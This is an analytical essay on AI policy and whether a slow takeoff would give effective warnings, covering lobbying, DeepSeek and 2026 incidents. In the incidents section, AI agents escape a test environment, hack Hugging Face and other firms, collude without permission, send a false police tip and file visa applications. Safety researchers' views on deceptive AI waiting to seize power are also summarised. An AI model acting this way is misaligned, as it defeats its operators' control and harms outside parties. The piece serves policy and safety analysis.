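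Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) argue in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* that ChatGPT was a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. They write that these companies now work in all three of Kingdon's streams. The companies hire leading researchers and pay for academic work, which affects what people see as a problem. They also sell governments technical solutions, lobby, fund political actors and exchange staff with government. If the same companies help to define the problem, supply the solution and influence the politicians, a policy window is likely to favour them. But the companies had most of this influence before 2022, so ChatGPT can at most have increased it.

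Lobbying figures fit the argument. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), published by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts the federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. The number was flat before ChatGPT, at 1,311 in 2020 and 1,332 in 2022. It then rose to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists that year. Many lobbyists have several clients, and the number of lobbyist-client pairs grew even faster, from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairs.

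The timing of the lobbying surge is clearer evidence of ChatGPT's influence than most of the policy record. But anyone who mentioned AI once in a year counts as an AI lobbyist, and some of the growth probably came from firms adding a fashionable term to work they were already doing. The counts also cannot establish Tanglis and O'Grady's conclusion that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, since companies hire lobbyists when they expect regulation too.

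Companies also changed what they asked for. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that the bill could hurt the state's innovation economy, and the governor vetoed it. A company can consistently support regulation and oppose a particular bill, but SB 1047 covered only the most advanced models, where the companies had said the danger lay.

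The AI Now Institute also argues that concern about existential risk in 2023 helped the industry by bringing governments and companies together in voluntary schemes and drawing attention away from harms already happening. The point about voluntary schemes is fair, since governments did rely heavily on companies' cooperation. The point about attention is harder to accept for the US, where those harms had barely figured in federal strategy even before ChatGPT.

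In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab examined 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France for signs of industry influence. They report 249 cases that fit their patterns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common narratives. The count is little help in judging whether the narratives changed any decision, but it shows that the industry's arguments were prominent at the same events that safety advocates had hoped to use.

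### DeepSeek as a second product moment

In January 2025 another AI release caused a shock, and the US government responded mainly by promising to compete harder. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 with its weights on 20 January, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science but stood out for its price. DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1-preview. It put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research, though later analyses questioned its efficiency claims.

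Like ChatGPT, R1 became an event because of how people responded to it. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on its adoption and outside analyses had circulated. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% because investors thought cheaper models might need fewer chips, but demand for AI chips did not fall over the next eighteen months. Taboga compares this with the release of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier but priced accordingly, and shares in rival Chinese laboratories fell the most, with Zhipu AI down 35%. Other news affected both periods, so the figures are only suggestive. Still, investors seem to have treated both releases as news about costs and competitors.

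Politicians saw a competitor as well. President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", as Meyer (2025) reports in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. A member of Biden's AI advisory committee had used the same phrase about ChatGPT to draw nearly the opposite lesson. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump was right to rescind Biden's safety rules, because China had not burdened its companies in the same way. Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Trump had revoked Biden's order the day R1 came out, so Sacks could use DeepSeek to justify that decision, but DeepSeek cannot have caused it.

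Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the US into the space race. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China* (2025) notes that American technology executives have a clear financial interest in this framing. A lobbyist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* said that lawmakers and the administration were both "laser-focused" on keeping the American lead. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* judged that R1 caused alarm but was not a turning point in the competition.

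R1 could also have alarmed people because its weights were public. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone can try to remove the model's safeguards. A government worried about misuse might have taken R1 as a sign that the most capable models would soon have the same problem. But the people in power in Washington were readier to hear about China, much as Elmore had been ready to hear about superintelligence.

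A product can demonstrate AI's abilities more convincingly than any expert can, because people can try it themselves. Whether those abilities are dangerous depends on what the system does when nobody is checking, who else gets hold of it, and what its successors will be like. A launch provides little evidence about any of these. It may even make AI look safer than it is, since companies try to train out alarming behaviour before releasing a model. Sydney is a partial exception because it visibly misbehaved, but it was too weak to carry out its threats.

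According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, a real incident would let advocates ask governments to respond to "demonstrated failures" rather than to a possible future. ChatGPT made that future easier to believe in, but in 2023 the people warning about extinction were still asking governments to act on a forecast.

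## Would a slow takeoff bring effective warnings?

The hope that a slow takeoff would alert everyone in time depends on four premises:

1. Weaker systems will fail or surprise people visibly before dangerous ones exist.
2. The public and governments will notice.
3. They will respond to the right danger.
4. The response will come in time and last.

If any of the four claims is false, the warnings won't be effective. ChatGPT mainly tested the second, because it drew attention without revealing much danger. The incidents of 2026 test all four, because AI agents broke into real systems that nobody had told them to enter.

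### Do weaker systems fail visibly first?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused it (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Other companies then disclosed similar behaviour. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) cites one account that put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. These failures were visible and fell far short of catastrophe, as the first premise predicts.

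A slow takeoff is less likely to bring warnings if AI systems deliberately hide what they are doing. Around the time of GPT-3, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a "homogeneous" takeoff, in which either all advanced AI systems share their developers' aims or none do. The systems would be alike because companies would copy the same model many times, use it to help build the next one, and imitate each other's methods. If the first advanced system were deceptive and its developers missed this in training, the others would probably be deceptive too. They could wait and then act together, and people would get no warning until it was too late to recover.

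Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected warnings unless progress was discontinuous. He argued that if abilities grow gradually, some systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it, and people will catch them. A third participant replied that gradual progress does not guarantee this. To take over, an AI must be able to seize power, to deceive, and to judge whether it is strong enough to succeed. On this view, an AI that learns to deceive and to judge its strength before it can seize power won't try until it can win. Shah accepted this for attempts to take over the world but still expected people to see lesser deceptions first.

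Part of the disagreement was about words. Hubinger counted only obvious, real-world harm from a deployed model as a warning shot, while Shah also counted deception that researchers caught in a laboratory. Shah gave probabilities for warnings of different sizes, assuming gradual progress and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI systems could do that much damage:

- 95% for minor damage, such as an AI assistant that lies about what it can do;
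- 90% for acts comparable to crimes, such as an AI that embezzles money from the company it runs;
- 60% for major damage, such as an AI that secretly plans to blow up a building and does so;
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

The Hugging Face attack roughly fits the 90% category. It also gives Hubinger some support, because agents running the same model cooperated without permission, as Muncaster (2026) reports in Infosecurity Magazine. But the agents were trying to complete test tasks, not waiting for a better opportunity to act, so the incident is good evidence that reckless systems will reveal themselves but weak evidence about whether patient systems will.

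### Will people notice?

ChatGPT's reception showed that attention can jump without a jump in capability, so it can also stay flat during one.

OpenAI was more hopeful in February 2023, arguing that releasing gradually stronger systems would give the public, institutions and lawmakers time to experience the technology, adapt to it and write rules. The reaction to ChatGPT supports part of this, since legislators debated AI much more once anyone could try it. But gradual release only familiarises people with released systems. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not public, so outsiders could learn what had happened only from Hugging Face or OpenAI.

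Companies were often slow to tell anyone. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't detect until late September that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July.

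The public may know even less about how companies use AI to build newer AI systems. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Without such a rule, a large jump in capability could happen inside a company before outsiders saw any sign of it.

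### Will they respond to the right danger?

After COVID-19, governments mostly responded to the disease itself and did little about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them and which could cause another pandemic. Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) took this as a bad sign for AI in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. Gain-of-function research should be fairly easy to restrict, because few scientists do it and governments often fund it. Soares had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI, but by October 2022 they had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected AI to be much harder, because companies have enormous financial reasons to press on and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

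Congress followed the same pattern in the eleven COVID laws that DeLeo and colleagues list from March to the third quarter of 2020, which dealt with relief, testing and treatment but did not try to prevent another pandemic. Those laws were passed during the emergency, so prevention might have come later. In August 2025 the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, noted that the US seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though countries had hardly coordinated. If so, the US took about five years to respond, and a slow takeoff might not last that long.

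Some commenters doubted that officials had seen any warning about laboratories, since many believed the virus came from animals. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Soares posted, expected people to explain away AI warnings too, for example by blaming one company's evil chief executive.

A similar dispute followed the Hugging Face attack. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from management's decisions and may help OpenAI defend itself. The paper has a point, but a company can be careless with a system that nobody knows how to control reliably. Carelessness calls for penalties and better security, while a control problem may also call for limits on what companies build.

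The supplement to Soares's book adds that early disasters will almost certainly implicate weaker AI, because a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. Companies could then offer stronger AI as the remedy. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping make a bioweapon, the chatbot's developer could say a smarter model would have recognized the trick.

The incidents of 2026 were closer to the feared danger than that, because they involved some of the most advanced models acting outside their operators' control. In October NIST and two American security agencies published guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses.

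### Can governments act in time?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares that COVID was only one example. Governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Kokotajlo suggested the response to the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons as possible successes, but still put the chance of sane government behaviour on AI at about 10%.

Another commenter thought that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. But the US and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit that spread, and could put pressure on smaller states. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg that found that things are easy to ban when nobody wants them much. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern warfare, and manufacturers had good substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments and companies,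 however, want AI very much. The atomic bomb is a worrying precedent, because Western governments listened to the physicists who warned about it and then built it as fast as they could. Washington's response to DeepSeek was much closer to that rush to build than to a ban.

Research on disasters gives some reason to prefer a slow takeoff. DeLeo and colleagues report that policy windows tend to open as officials accumulate experience with a problem, rather than after a single event. Slow-onset crises also give officials time, but they mostly use it to prepare for the harm and seldom change the conditions that produce it. When bird flu threatened, American policymakers revised emergency management and the liability laws for vaccines. The equivalent for AI would be better incident response, with little change in how companies develop the models.

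### The responses of 2026

Most of the new measures up to December were non-binding. The binding ones used existing laws, and several concerned what OpenAI had already done.

| Response | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama and California subpoenas to OpenAI | August and September | Binding |
| EU scrutiny under the AI Act | From the autumn | Binding powers, including fines |
| California's incident-reporting law | In force before the incidents | Binding, but narrow |
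| White House demand for incident reports | October | Called mandatory, with no stated penalties |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July | Non-binding |
| White House accord with AI companies | September | Non-binding |
| Federal guidance on control incidents | October | Non-binding |
| US–Chinese talks on AI | September and November | No binding agreement |
| Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" | November | Non-binding proposal |
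| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Bill, not passed |

The reporting laws do not clearly cover the new incidents. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and began to investigate. It is unclear whether EU law required a report, because its definition of a serious incident centres on harms such as death and disrupted infrastructure. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and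 Anthropic as soon as that month.

The White House first chose self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

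The tone was sharper ten days later, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live government website. The department processed none of them. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies have a national security obligation to disclose such incidents. Its statement named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force later urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page from the software vendor Emergent. There is a case for limiting liability, because companies have a reason to say less when an honest report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

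Some proposals went much further. A week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to outline a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced their bill to outlaw superintelligent AI.

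Diplomatic efforts were less detailed. Axios reported in September that the US and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Trump said in November that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but didn't say what these were. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, and Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

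### Comparison with 2023

Washington acted faster in 2026 than it had after ChatGPT's release. Biden signed his executive order eleven months after the release, and the required reports began in January 2024, according to Boak (2024) in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The White House demanded incident reports 80 days after OpenAI's admission in 2026. This demand also addressed loss of control more directly, since companies had to report what their agents had actually done.

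But the order that Trump later revoked was backed by a statute, and it required reports on training and tests before anything had gone wrong. The accord that the White House obtained in 2026, after a real attack, is more like the voluntary commitments it obtained in July 2023, after a chatbot launch. Both provided for outside testing.

AI companies may be the more important audience. In replies to Soares, Hubinger hoped that warning shots would influence laboratories already sensitive to AI risk, and Shah expected them to bring more work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and to make companies more willing to adopt particular safety techniques. OpenAI did react quickly. On 26 September 2026 it announced a pause in training its most advanced models, and two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns (Ortutay,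 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

However, Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks. By mid-November, Epoch AI was comparing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best public model. A company can respond within days, but it can also decide on its own when to end that response.

### Signs of habituation

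Habituation, which some people call "frog boiling", means that people become less alarmed as similar events recur without disaster. The supplement to Soares's book predicts this for AI, saying that when systems try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news".

American officials became more alarmed over the first few months. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records on one attack. By the end of September, California was investigating "incidents" rather than a single attack, and in October the White House reacted strongly to visa applications that had done no apparent harm. Earlier laboratory tests had drawn a muted response, which suggests that real victims matter. Still, a few months is too short to rule out habituation. Official activity is also a poor measure of public alarm, and Dempsey warns that much of it may be "churn".

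Investors may be further along in getting used to such warnings. Basu reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, which also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but a warning that made headlines when executives signed it in 2023 was now included in a document meant to sell shares.

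### Two forecasts

Two commenters on So8res's post put numbers on warning shots. The forecaster Eli Lifland assumed that AI would otherwise lead to catastrophe and asked how likely warning shots were to bring about a flourishing future instead. Lifland multiplied four rough estimates:

- 75% that at least one warning shot happens;
- 50% that people working on AI risk have a plan for responding well;
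- 35% that they have enough influence to get it carried out;
- 5% that the plan makes the difference.

The result is 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05, or about 0.66%.

Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot much less likely, at under 10%, but expected more from it. If one occurred, Larsen gave an 80% chance that the world would put more resources into alignment and develop AI more cautiously, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplied together, these estimates put the chance of a warning shot that prompts a sufficient response below 5.6%.

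Lifland estimated how often a warning would change the outcome, while Larsen estimated how often a warning, a response and a good outcome would all occur, including cases that would have gone well anyway. Their estimates differ more once a warning has happened, when Lifland's remaining numbers give about 0.9% and Larsen's give 56%. They also expected different people to act. Lifland's estimate depends on advocates with a plan, while Larsen thought AI researchers would be easier to persuade than governments.

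Lifland's broad definition also includes events that frighten people without accurately representing the main danger, so the Hugging Face attack qualifies. Raising his first number from 75% to 100% barely changes the result, because the final number, 5%, has a much larger effect. Larsen's optimism depended partly on OpenAI moving most of its resources to alignment research after a warning. Habryka offered to bet against this in 2022, and a training pause and one delayed model are a much smaller response than Larsen described.
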